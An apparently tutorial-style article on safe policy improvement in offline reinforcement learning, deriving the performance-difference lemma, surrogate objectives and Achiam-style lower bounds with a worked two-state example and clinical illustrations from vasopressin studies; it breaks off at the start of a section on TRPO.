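# Safe policy improvement from offline data: performance-difference bounds, trust regions and state-distribution ratios

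## Learning a better policy from a fixed log

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a *policy*, a rule for making a series of decisions, from a *log*, a fixed record of earlier decisions, with no chance to try anything out. In safe policy improvement, one branch of the field, some policy is already in use and the new one must do no worse. This is difficult because the log shows what happened under the old policy, and a policy that chooses differently will run into situations that the log hardly contains.

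People learn from logs when experiments on the live system cost too much or put someone at risk. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. In all three, people are part of the environment, so accurate simulators are hard to get, and a learner's early mistakes would affect real patients or students. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, add that a hospital or product manager will not usually let an untested policy replace the current one without some guarantee about how the two compare.

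In septic shock, an infection drives the patient's blood pressure dangerously low, and doctors first give norepinephrine to raise it. They may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but there is little agreement on when to do so. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to start vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, divided into one-hour steps. They then compared the rule with what clinicians had done for 10,217 patients elsewhere in the United States. Clinicians had started vasopressin in 31% of those patients, but under the rule 87% would have received it, generally earlier and while on a lower dose of norepinephrine.

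A reweighting estimate gave the rule a higher average reward than the clinicians' decisions, and patients whose care happened to agree with it had lower odds of dying in hospital (an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81). But no doctor had yet treated anyone by the rule, and it differs greatly from the practice that produced the data. Even among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose doctors started it at some point, the recommended and actual starting hours matched only 14% of the time. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, which applies offline learning to another hospital drug, describes the same problem: the further a learned policy departs from clinicians' behaviour, the less confidence anyone can have in an evaluation based on their records.

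A randomised trial has since produced discouraging evidence. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that the trial, published in JAMA, found that earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, apparently the same study, compares adding vasopressin once the other drugs reach the equivalent of 0.1 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine with waiting until 0.4. The trial therefore tested a fixed earlier threshold for all patients rather than the learned rule, which also takes account of organ failure, lactate and the time since shock began. Still, starting earlier was a large part of what the rule recommended, and the trial did not find the benefit that the records suggested.

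### States, actions and returns

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each action in each state, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. In the vasopressin study, the state is a patient's condition in a given hour, the action is to start the drug or not, and the reward is a weighted combination of survival, blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

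The Markov assumption is hard to satisfy with hospital records. If doctors respond to something that the records omit, such as the source of the infection, the recorded state is incomplete and even a perfect algorithm can learn the wrong policy from the log. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an omitted factor could explain their whole mortality result if it raised both agreement with the rule and mortality by a little over 45%. The theory of safe policy improvement mostly assumes that the state is complete.

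A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state. The *behaviour policy*, $\mu$, is the one that produced the log. The quality of a policy is its expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that come later. *ABC’S of AI*, a commentary on the vasopressin study for clinicians, explains that values near 1 favour long-term results such as survival, and values near 0 favour quick physiological improvement. Small changes in $\gamma$ can matter a great deal. The study used 0.99 per hour, at which a reward 120 hours away keeps about 30% of its weight. At 0.95 it keeps 0.2%. When the researchers reran the analysis at 0.95, the odds ratio for death moved to 0.91, with a confidence interval (0.79 to 1.11) that includes no effect at all.

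Three further quantities describe how good it is to be somewhere and to do something there. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between them, here for the behaviour policy:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s).$$

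A positive advantage means that taking $a$ in that state and following $\mu$ afterwards gives a higher expected return than following $\mu$ from the start. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from the condition that $\mu$ is followed afterwards. Averaging over the new policy's choices gives the expected advantage $A^\mu(s,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A^\mu(s,a)$, which is the gain from using $\pi$ for one action in $s$ and then returning to $\mu$. If that one action is drawn from $\mu$ instead, the expected advantage is zero in every state.

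It also matters which states a policy reaches. The *visitation distribution* of $\pi$ is

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s).$$

One way to read the formula is as a recipe. Pick a time $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, run the policy up to that time, and note the state: $d^\pi$ is the distribution of the state noted. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For processes that end, like a hospital stay, Jiang and Xie use the usual convention of an absorbing end state, in which the process stays for ever and earns nothing. The return is then the average reward over visited states, scaled up:

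$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi}[r(s,a)].$$

A log from $\mu$ supplies states in the proportions of $d^\mu$, whereas this formula needs them in the proportions of $d^\pi$.

### Comparing two policies

*Importance sampling* estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by weighting each sample with the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[f(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,f(a)\Big].$$

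This method works only if $\mu$ gives some probability to everything that $\pi$ might do. The vasopressin study used a version of it for its reweighting estimate, and the uncertainty can be large. On the 628 held-out patients from the California data, the estimated gain was 15 on the study's own reward scale, with a confidence interval from −48 to 129.

For the distance between two policies in a state, the most convenient measure is *total variation*, half the summed absolute difference between their action probabilities:

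$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If two policies' action distributions are a distance $\alpha$ apart in some state, we can draw an action from each policy jointly so that each action keeps its correct probabilities and the two actions differ with probability at most $\alpha$. *OSIL* (2026), a paper on learning from logged trajectories, uses this fact in its proofs.

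Algorithms more often control the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities under $p$. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite when $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. *Pinsker's inequality* links the two measures: $\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)/2}$. A cap on the KL divergence is therefore also a cap on total variation, and a theorem about the second applies to an algorithm that limits the first.

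### What "safe" means

The formal definition concerns an algorithm that takes in a log and returns a policy $\pi$. The algorithm achieves safe policy improvement over a *baseline policy* $\pi_{\text{base}}$ if

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_{\text{base}}) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) both use essentially this condition. The probability is over the logs that the old policy could have produced by chance. The algorithm may return a different policy for each log, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the returned policy must perform no more than the slack $\zeta$ below the baseline. Despite its name, the definition therefore does not require any improvement. An algorithm that always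 returns the baseline satisfies it with $\zeta$ and $\delta$ both zero. The interesting algorithms satisfy it and also find a better policy when the log allows.

Engelen and colleagues use the behaviour policy as the baseline, which is the usual choice. But the two can differ, as when a hospital judges a new policy against its written guideline while its log comes from doctors who follow the guideline loosely. The behaviour policy may also be unknown. No document gives the probability that a particular doctor starts vasopressin in a particular hour, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where the algorithm must estimate such probabilities from the log.

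Much of the literature promises "guaranteed improvement" in a weaker sense, with no $\delta$ anywhere. A typical theorem there shows that a new policy is at least as good as the old one if certain advantages and state distributions, known exactly, satisfy some inequality. Petrik and colleagues point to Kakade and Langford's work of 2002 and to later work by Pirotta and others as examples of algorithms that move from each policy to a provably better one. Theorems of this kind are true and useful, but anyone with a finite log has only estimates of the quantities in them, and a policy that passes the test on estimates may fail it on the true values. The definition that Petrik and colleagues adopt falls somewhere in between. They call a policy safe if its true return is guaranteed to be at least the baseline's, again without a $\delta$, and they assume a known limit on the error of their model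 of the environment for every state and action. When that limit itself comes from data it holds only with some probability, and $\delta$ returns by that route. (They also use $\zeta$ for a guaranteed gain over the baseline, where the definition above uses it for a tolerated loss.)

In reinforcement learning, "safe" can also mean staying out of dangerous states. Galesloot and colleagues distinguish this from safe policy improvement, which limits how far average performance can fall but doesn't ensure that the policy meets a separate safety requirement. For that, they add a *shield*, which removes any action after which the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state could be too low. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives separate bounds on return and accumulated safety cost, both relative to the behaviour policy.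 *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects whole logged trajectories that incurred no safety cost and imitates them. A policy can be safe in either sense without being safe in the other. For example, a drug rule might raise the average return while letting more patients' blood pressure fall dangerously low, if the reward gives that too little weight.

### A two-state example

A small MDP shows how a policy that appears better than the behaviour policy can be much worse. Every episode begins in state $s_0$, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action $b$ gives no reward and leads to $s_1$, where action $c$ gives a reward of 2, action $d$ gives none, and both end the episode. The behaviour policy $\mu$ rarely chooses $b$, but when it reaches $s_1$ it usually chooses $c$. The candidate $\pi$ usually chooses $b$ and then usually chooses $d$.

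| State | Action | Reward | Next | $\mu$ | $\pi$ | $Q^\mu$ | $A^\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $a$ | 1 | end | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.062 |
| $s_0$ | $b$ | 0 | $s_1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.558 |
| $s_1$ | $c$ | 2 | end | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| $s_1$ | $d$ | 0 | end | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.8 |

The values follow from working backwards. In $s_1$ the behaviour policy earns $V^\mu(s_1) = 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Going there from $s_0$ is therefore worth $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$ after discounting, and

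$$J(\mu) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1.62 = 1.062.$$

The candidate earns only $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ in $s_1$, so

$$J(\pi) = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.424.$$

With $\mu$ as the baseline and a slack of $\zeta = 0.1$, a policy needs a return of at least 0.962, and $\pi$ falls far short. An algorithm can still satisfy the definition if it occasionally returns $\pi$. With $\delta = 0.05$, it may return policies below the threshold on at most one log in twenty.

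The expected advantages separate the good half of $\pi$ from the bad half:

$$A^\mu(s_0,\pi) = 0.1 \times (-0.062) + 0.9 \times 0.558 = 0.496,$$

$$A^\mu(s_1,\pi) = 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times (-1.8) = -1.40.$$

The first number reflects a real gain in $s_0$, since a policy that copied $\pi$ there and $\mu$ in $s_1$ would earn $1.062 + 0.496 = 1.558$, well above the baseline. The loss comes from $s_1$, where the log has little data. Of 1,000 episodes from $\mu$, about 100 reach $s_1$ and about 10 include action $d$, which $\pi$ would take in 72% of its episodes. The discounted visitation of $s_1$ is $d^\mu(s_1) = 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$ under $\mu$ and $d^\pi(s_1) = 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.081$ under $\pi$, nine times as much. The performance-difference lemma recovers the shortfall of 0.638 exactly from the two expected advantages, but it weights them by $d^\pi$.

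## The performance-difference lemma

For any two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$ in the same MDP,

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\big].$$

The advantages in this formula belong to the old policy, while the states and actions come from running the new one. The formula is exact however much the two policies differ. In the example, $d^\pi(s_0) = 0.1$ and $d^\pi(s_1) = 0.081$. Dividing by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ gives weights of 1 and 0.81, and so

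$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = 0.496 - 0.81 \times 1.40 = -0.638,$$

which matches the direct calculation, $0.424 - 1.062$.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes the lemma as decomposing the improvement into the old policy's advantages and the new policy's visitation distribution. The log provides direct information only about the advantages, because it records what happened when $\mu$ continued after each logged action, and $A^\mu$ summarises that information.

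### Proof by telescoping

Written one step ahead, the action value is $Q^\mu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\mu(s')]$, and subtracting $V^\mu(s)$ gives the advantage. Now let $\pi$ choose the actions. At every step $t$ of its path,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[A^\mu(s_t,a_t)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_t + \gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)\big].$$

Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add up the steps from 0 to $m$. The value of each intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign as the next state and once with a minus sign as the current one, and both times with the same power of $\gamma$. These terms cancel, and only the two ends remain:

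$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[A^\mu(s_t,a_t)] = \sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_t] + \gamma^{m+1}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V^\mu(s_{m+1})] - \mathbb{E}[V^\mu(s_0)].$$

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes the proof in this form, which makes the middle term easy to see. If rewards are bounded, so is $V^\mu$, and the middle term shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. The sum of rewards becomes $J(\pi)$, and the last term is $J(\mu)$ because both policies start from the same state distribution.

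We complete the proof by grouping the left-hand side by state. The total discounted weight on a state $s$ is $\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr_\pi(s_t = s)$, which equals $d^\pi(s)/(1-\gamma)$ by the definition of the visitation distribution.

*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) derives the same result by recursion. The recursion can be interpreted using a policy that follows $\pi$ for the first $k$ steps and $\mu$ from then on. This policy is $\mu$ when $k=0$ and approaches $\pi$ as $k$ grows. Letting $\pi$ choose one more action changes the return by $\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[A^\mu(s_k,\pi)]$, and the lemma adds up these changes. In the example, letting $\pi$ choose only the first action gives the return of 1.558 found earlier, and letting it choose the second as well lowers the return by 1.134, to 0.424.

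The lemma's leading constant varies between texts. The lecture notes *MDP Planning* leave the visitation weights unnormalised, so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ disappears. Sun's version for a process with a fixed number of steps and no discounting is a plain sum of expected advantages, with a separate advantage function for each step.

### Improving without knowing where the policy goes

If $A^\mu(s,\pi) \ge 0$ in every state, the average in the lemma is non-negative, so $J(\pi) \ge J(\mu)$ whatever $d^\pi$ is. This is the classical policy improvement theorem. Since the lemma holds for any starting distribution, including one that always starts in the same state, $\pi$ is at least as good as $\mu$ from every state.

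If we know the advantages, we can always find such a policy. The average of $A^\mu(s,a)$ over $\mu$'s actions is zero, so at least one action in each state has a non-negative advantage. The *greedy* policy takes the action with the highest advantage. *Policy iteration* alternates between evaluating the current policy and replacing it with the greedy one, and each new policy does at least as well as the last. In the two-state example, one round is enough because the greedy policy chooses $b$ and then $c$ and earns $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, the most any policy can earn there.

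The condition is sufficient but much stronger than necessary. If $\pi$ still takes $b$ 90% of the time in $s_0$, it has the same expected return as $\mu$ when it chooses $c$ about 59% of the time in $s_1$, although $\mu$ chooses $c$ 90% of the time. The gain in $s_0$ offsets the loss from choosing $c$ less often in $s_1$.

The loss from a bad decision in a state depends on how often the policy visits that state. A policy that copied $\mu$ in $s_0$ and $\pi$ in $s_1$ would lose only $0.09 \times 1.40 = 0.126$, because it would seldom reach $s_1$. The candidate $\pi$ makes the same choices in $s_1$ but loses 1.134 there, because its choice in $s_0$ takes it to $s_1$ nine times as often. Negative advantages do little harm only in states that the new policy rarely visits, and its own choices determine which states those are.

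*MDP Planning* compares the lemma to a Taylor expansion, with $Q^\mu$ in the role of the gradient and no remainder term. The comparison is useful as long as one remembers that the lemma is exact because it uses $d^\pi$, the state distribution of the new policy. A Taylor expansion uses only quantities measured at the current point, which makes it approximate.

### Greedy updates with estimated values

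If we estimate $A^\mu$ from the log and $d^\pi$ by some method, then choose the policy that maximises the resulting expression, we favour actions that the estimate overrates. In an example from *MDP Planning*, one action is truly worth 0.9 and another 1.0, so overrating the first by 0.2 reverses the choice. Jiang and Xie give the statistical version for a single-state problem in which the learner picks the action with the highest average logged reward. An action with very few samples can, by chance, have a higher average than a good action with plenty of data. A larger set of candidate policies makes such errors more likely.

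In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Kakade and Langford asked whether any measure of performance was sure to improve at each update, how hard it was to verify an improvement, and how good the policy would be after a reasonable number of updates. They found the standard methods unsatisfactory on all three counts, and this problem led to the lemma's best-known statement. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) calls their paper "one of the first references" for the discounted version.

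For greedy methods, they quoted a known bound. Let $\tilde V$ be an approximation to $V^\mu$ whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, and let $\pi$ choose the action that looks best one step ahead, the one with the highest $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde V(s')]$. Then for every state

$$V^\pi(s) \ge V^\mu(s) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The lemma gives a short proof. A one-step lookahead with $\tilde V$ estimates each action's value to within $\gamma\varepsilon$. It can overrate the action it ranks highest by up to $\gamma\varepsilon$ and underrate the alternatives by up to the same amount, so the chosen action is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ worse than $\mu$'s average action. Every expected advantage is therefore at least $-2\gamma\varepsilon$, and multiplying by the lemma's factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ limits the loss relative to $\mu$ to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

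At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound allows a loss of 198 times the error in the value function, and a two-state MDP attains it. Suppose that $\mu$ always moves from state $x$ to an absorbing state $y$ and receives zero reward throughout. The alternative action in $x$ is to stay there, with a reward of $-2\gamma\varepsilon$. If $\tilde V$ is too high by $\varepsilon$ in $x$ and too low by $\varepsilon$ in $y$, the two actions look equally good, and the tie may be broken in favour of staying in $x$ for ever. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss per step is only about 0.02, but the policy repeats the mistake at every step, so its total discounted loss is 1.98.

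The bound also depends on the error in the worst state. Kakade and Langford point out that this error is much harder to control than the average error over visited states, which ordinary regression reduces. The difference matters a great deal with a fixed log, because a regression can fit the logged states closely and still be badly wrong in a state that $\mu$ rarely reached.

Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its return, were the other standard approach. They had difficulty because the gradient weights each state by how often the *current* policy visits it. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states with the goal at the far end, where random actions lead backwards more often than forwards. A random policy needs on the order of $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

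They called the difficulty a "measure mismatch". The effect of a small change to a policy depends on advantages averaged over the states it already visits, but the gap between that policy and an optimal one depends on the same advantages averaged over the states that the *optimal* policy visits. A policy can therefore appear to leave no room for improvement on its own states while being far from optimal. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small share of the greedy policy into the old one at each update, which guarantees improvement if the share is small enough. To deal with the mismatch, they also assumed that the agent could restart from a broad spread of states, including ones it would seldom reach by itself. Offline learning can't use this remedy because the data have already been collected.

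### How an error in the critic enters

The cancellation in the proof does not require $V^\mu$ to be the true value function. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves a version with an arbitrary function in its place, and Jiang and Xie give one for an arbitrary *critic* $f(s,a)$, a learned estimate of the action value. Write $f(s,\pi)$ for the average of $f$ over $\pi$'s actions, and let

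$$(\mathcal{T}^\mu f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s',\mu)]$$

be the value that $f$ ought to give to $(s,a)$, judging by the reward and by its own values one step later. The difference between $f$ and $\mathcal{T}^\mu f$ is the *Bellman error*, and it is zero everywhere if $f = Q^\mu$. With $d^\pi$ and $d^\mu$ now also covering the actions taken, Jiang and Xie's identity is

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f(s,\pi) - f(s,\mu)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\mathcal{T}^\mu f - f] + \mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}[f - \mathcal{T}^\mu f]\Big).$$

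The first term is the improvement the critic predicts. The other two correct this prediction, and the second averages the critic's errors over states and actions the new policy visits.

Suppose a critic for the two-state example is correct except that it values action $d$ in $s_1$ at 2.2 instead of 0. A function approximator that treats $c$ and $d$ as similar could easily make this error, because $d$ appears in only about 1% of logged episodes. Even with the correct visitation distribution $d^\pi$, the predicted improvement is $0.496 + 0.81 \times 0.14 = 0.609$. Adding the middle term, $-1.247$, gives the true value of $-0.638$.

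The last term, the only one we can measure directly from the log, is exactly zero because the error at $d$ cancels the inconsistency it creates one step earlier, at $b$, when both are weighted by $\mu$'s visits. Squaring the errors would prevent the cancellation, but $d$ is so rare in the log that its squared error would still have little weight.

### The mirrored form

The lemma holds for any pair of policies, so nothing prevents us from exchanging them:

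$$J(\mu) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\mu}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Now the states come from $\mu$ and the advantages belong to $\pi$. Reverse the sign and expand the advantage, using $V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi)$, and the result is

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi) - Q^\pi(s,\mu)\big].$$

*Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) prints the two forms side by side as a single chain of equalities.

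For the example we need the action values under $\pi$. In $s_1$ they are still 2 for $c$ and 0 for $d$, since both actions end the episode, but $\pi$ earns only 0.4 there on average. Action $b$ in $s_0$ is therefore worth $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, where under $\mu$ it was worth 1.62. The two differences are

$$Q^\pi(s_0,\pi) - Q^\pi(s_0,\mu) = 0.424 - 0.936 = -0.512,$$

$$Q^\pi(s_1,\pi) - Q^\pi(s_1,\mu) = 0.4 - 1.8 = -1.40.$$

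Under $\mu$ the weights are 1 and $0.009/0.1 = 0.09$, and $-0.512 - 0.09 \times 1.40 = -0.638$, as before.

Both forms give the same total, but they attribute the loss to different states. In the original form, $\pi$'s choice in $s_0$ is a gain and the whole loss comes from $s_1$. In the mirrored form, $s_0$ accounts for four fifths of the loss, because the value of $b$ already reflects what $\pi$ will do next.

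This form is useful for offline data because the expectation is over logged states and the logged actions can serve as samples from the behaviour policy $\mu$, so we don't need to know $\mu$'s probabilities. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a pessimistic method on this form, with a critic chosen to be unfavourable to the new policy while remaining consistent with the data.

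The difficulty is now estimating $Q^\pi$, the value of continuing with a policy that nobody has run. $Q^\mu$ is easier to estimate, because one can average the returns that followed each logged action. Estimating $Q^\pi$ requires an *off-policy* critic, which pieces together single logged transitions and fills in the value of the actions that $\pi$ would take next. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that repeated regression of this kind can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter linear model that contains the exact answer.

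The mirrored form also depends on $d^\pi$, because exchanging the policies in Jiang and Xie's identity still leaves a correction that averages the critic's Bellman errors over the new policy's visits. If an off-policy critic carries the same mistaken value of 2.2 for $d$ back to $s_0$, it estimates the value of action $b$ as 1.944 instead of 0.36. The mirrored form then predicts an improvement of 0.768, which is even further from the truth than the 0.609 above.

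The original form needs a critic only for the policy that produced the data, but it also needs the new policy's state distribution. The mirrored form uses the logged states but needs a critic for the new policy, whose actions may be rare in the log. Trust regions and state ratios both start from the original form and differ in how they handle the lack of states from the new policy.

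## Replacing the new policy's states with the old policy's

The simplest way to deal with the missing states is to assume that the new policy visits the same ones as the old policy. In the performance-difference lemma, this means putting $d^\mu$ in place of $d^\pi$:

$$L_\mu(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,A^\mu(s,a)\Big].$$

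This quantity is the *surrogate*. The right-hand expression applies importance sampling to a single action, with the *action ratio* $\pi(a\mid s)/\mu(a\mid s)$ as the weight. Once we have the advantages, we can therefore estimate the surrogate from logged states and actions.

In the two-state example, $\mu$'s visits give $s_0$ a weight of 1 and $s_1$ a weight of 0.09, so the surrogate predicts a gain:

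$$L_\mu(\pi) = 0.496 - 0.09 \times 1.40 = 0.370.$$

The true change is $-0.638$. Both expected advantages in the surrogate are correct, but it gives $s_1$ too little weight because it uses the state distribution of $\mu$, which seldom visits $s_1$, while $\pi$ visits it more often.

### Small changes to the policy

For small policy changes, the surrogate still approximates the true improvement well. Differentiating the exact lemma with respect to the policy's parameters gives two terms by the product rule. One comes from the change in $d^\pi$, multiplied by $A^\mu(s,\pi)$, and the other comes from the change in $A^\mu(s,\pi)$ with the states held fixed. At $\pi=\mu$ the expected advantage is zero in every state, so the first term vanishes and the second is the surrogate's gradient. The surrogate therefore matches the true improvement in both value and gradient at $\mu$. Schulman, Levine and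 colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that a sufficiently small step that raises the surrogate also raises the return, but this does not determine how large the step can be.

The example shows where the agreement ends. Let $\pi_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\mu + \alpha\pi$ be the policy that follows $\pi$ for a random share $\alpha$ of its decisions and $\mu$ for the rest. It chooses $b$ in $s_0$ with probability $0.1 + 0.8\alpha$ and $c$ in $s_1$ with probability $0.9 - 0.7\alpha$, and its return works out as

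$$J(\pi_\alpha) = 1.062 + 0.37\,\alpha - 1.008\,\alpha^2.$$

The surrogate for the mixture is $0.37\alpha$, the tangent to this curve at $\alpha = 0$. The true return peaks at $\alpha \approx 0.18$, where the gain is 0.034. Above $\alpha \approx 0.37$ the mixture is worse than $\mu$, but the surrogate keeps rising, reaching 0.370 at $\alpha = 1$.

The mixture's probability of taking $b$ is $0.8\alpha$ higher than $\mu$'s, and its expected advantage in $s_1$ is $-1.40\alpha$. The surrogate leaves out only the product of these two effects, discounted by one step, which is the quadratic term $0.9 \times 0.8\alpha \times 1.40\alpha = 1.008\alpha^2$. The surrogate can therefore be wrong only if the new policy differs from the old one both in which states it reaches and in how it acts there.

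### How far the visited states can move

We can limit the surrogate's error without knowing $d^\pi$ by looking at how differently the two policies act in the states that $\mu$ visits. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that

$$\|d^\pi - d^\mu\|_1 \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\mu(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

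where the left-hand side is the summed absolute difference over states. Their proof compares two matrix inverses, but there is a shorter route. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of starting states, and let $P_\pi$ move a distribution over states one step forward under $\pi$. The visit at time zero has weight $1-\gamma$, and each later visit comes from the one before it, so

$$d^\pi = (1-\gamma)\,p_0 + \gamma P_\pi d^\pi,$$

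and likewise for $\mu$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$d^\pi - d^\mu = \gamma P_\pi (d^\pi - d^\mu) + \gamma (P_\pi - P_\mu)\,d^\mu.$$

Applying the same transition rule to two distributions cannot increase the $L_1$ distance between them, so the first term on the right has norm at most $\gamma\|d^\pi - d^\mu\|_1$. The second term is the difference, scaled by $\gamma$, between the next-state distributions that the two policies produce from $\mu$'s states. These differ by no more than the action distributions do, so this term has norm at most $2\gamma$ times the average total variation between the policies. Collecting the terms and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the inequality.

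In the example, the total variation between the policies is 0.8 in $s_0$, 0.7 in $s_1$ and 0 in the end state. Its average over $d^\mu$ is 0.0863, so the inequality limits the shift to $18 \times 0.0863 = 1.55$, while the actual shift is 0.144. Nearly all of the difference comes from the factor $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, which allows for the possibility that two policies visit different states forever after they first diverge. In this example, both policies reach the same end state within two steps.

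### The lower bound

The surrogate's error is the difference between the two visitation distributions, averaged against the expected advantages and scaled by $1/(1-\gamma)$. It cannot exceed the total shift multiplied by the largest expected advantage, $\varepsilon_\pi = \max_s |A^\mu(s,\pi)|$. Combining this with the limit on the shift gives the lower bound of Achiam and colleagues:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L_\mu(\pi) - \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\mu(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

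The same expression is an upper bound if the penalty is added instead of subtracted. Achiam and colleagues apply this upper bound to safety costs, such as a robot's visits to a forbidden area, which must stay below a limit while the return increases.

For the candidate $\pi$, $\varepsilon_\pi = 1.40$ and the penalty is 21.7, so the theorem guarantees that the return falls by at most 21.4. This bound is true but useless, because returns in this MDP lie between 0 and 1.8 and no policy could lose more than 1.062 relative to $\mu$.

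Bounds of this kind are also loose outside this example. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, adapt a policy trained offline to a new goal without retraining it, and derive a similar bound that uses the largest total variation instead of the average. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the coefficient $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 19,800. They measured a total variation close to 1 in the worst state, so they treat the bound as a qualitative description of the trade-off, not a prediction of return.

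The theorem has a more general form, with any function of the state in place of $V^\mu$. If that function is $V^\pi$, the penalty disappears and the result is the mirrored form of the lemma. The penalty can therefore be read as an allowance for the error from using the old policy's value function instead of the new policy's, which an exact answer would need.

### Which constant belongs to which definition

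Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, rests on an earlier version of the bound:

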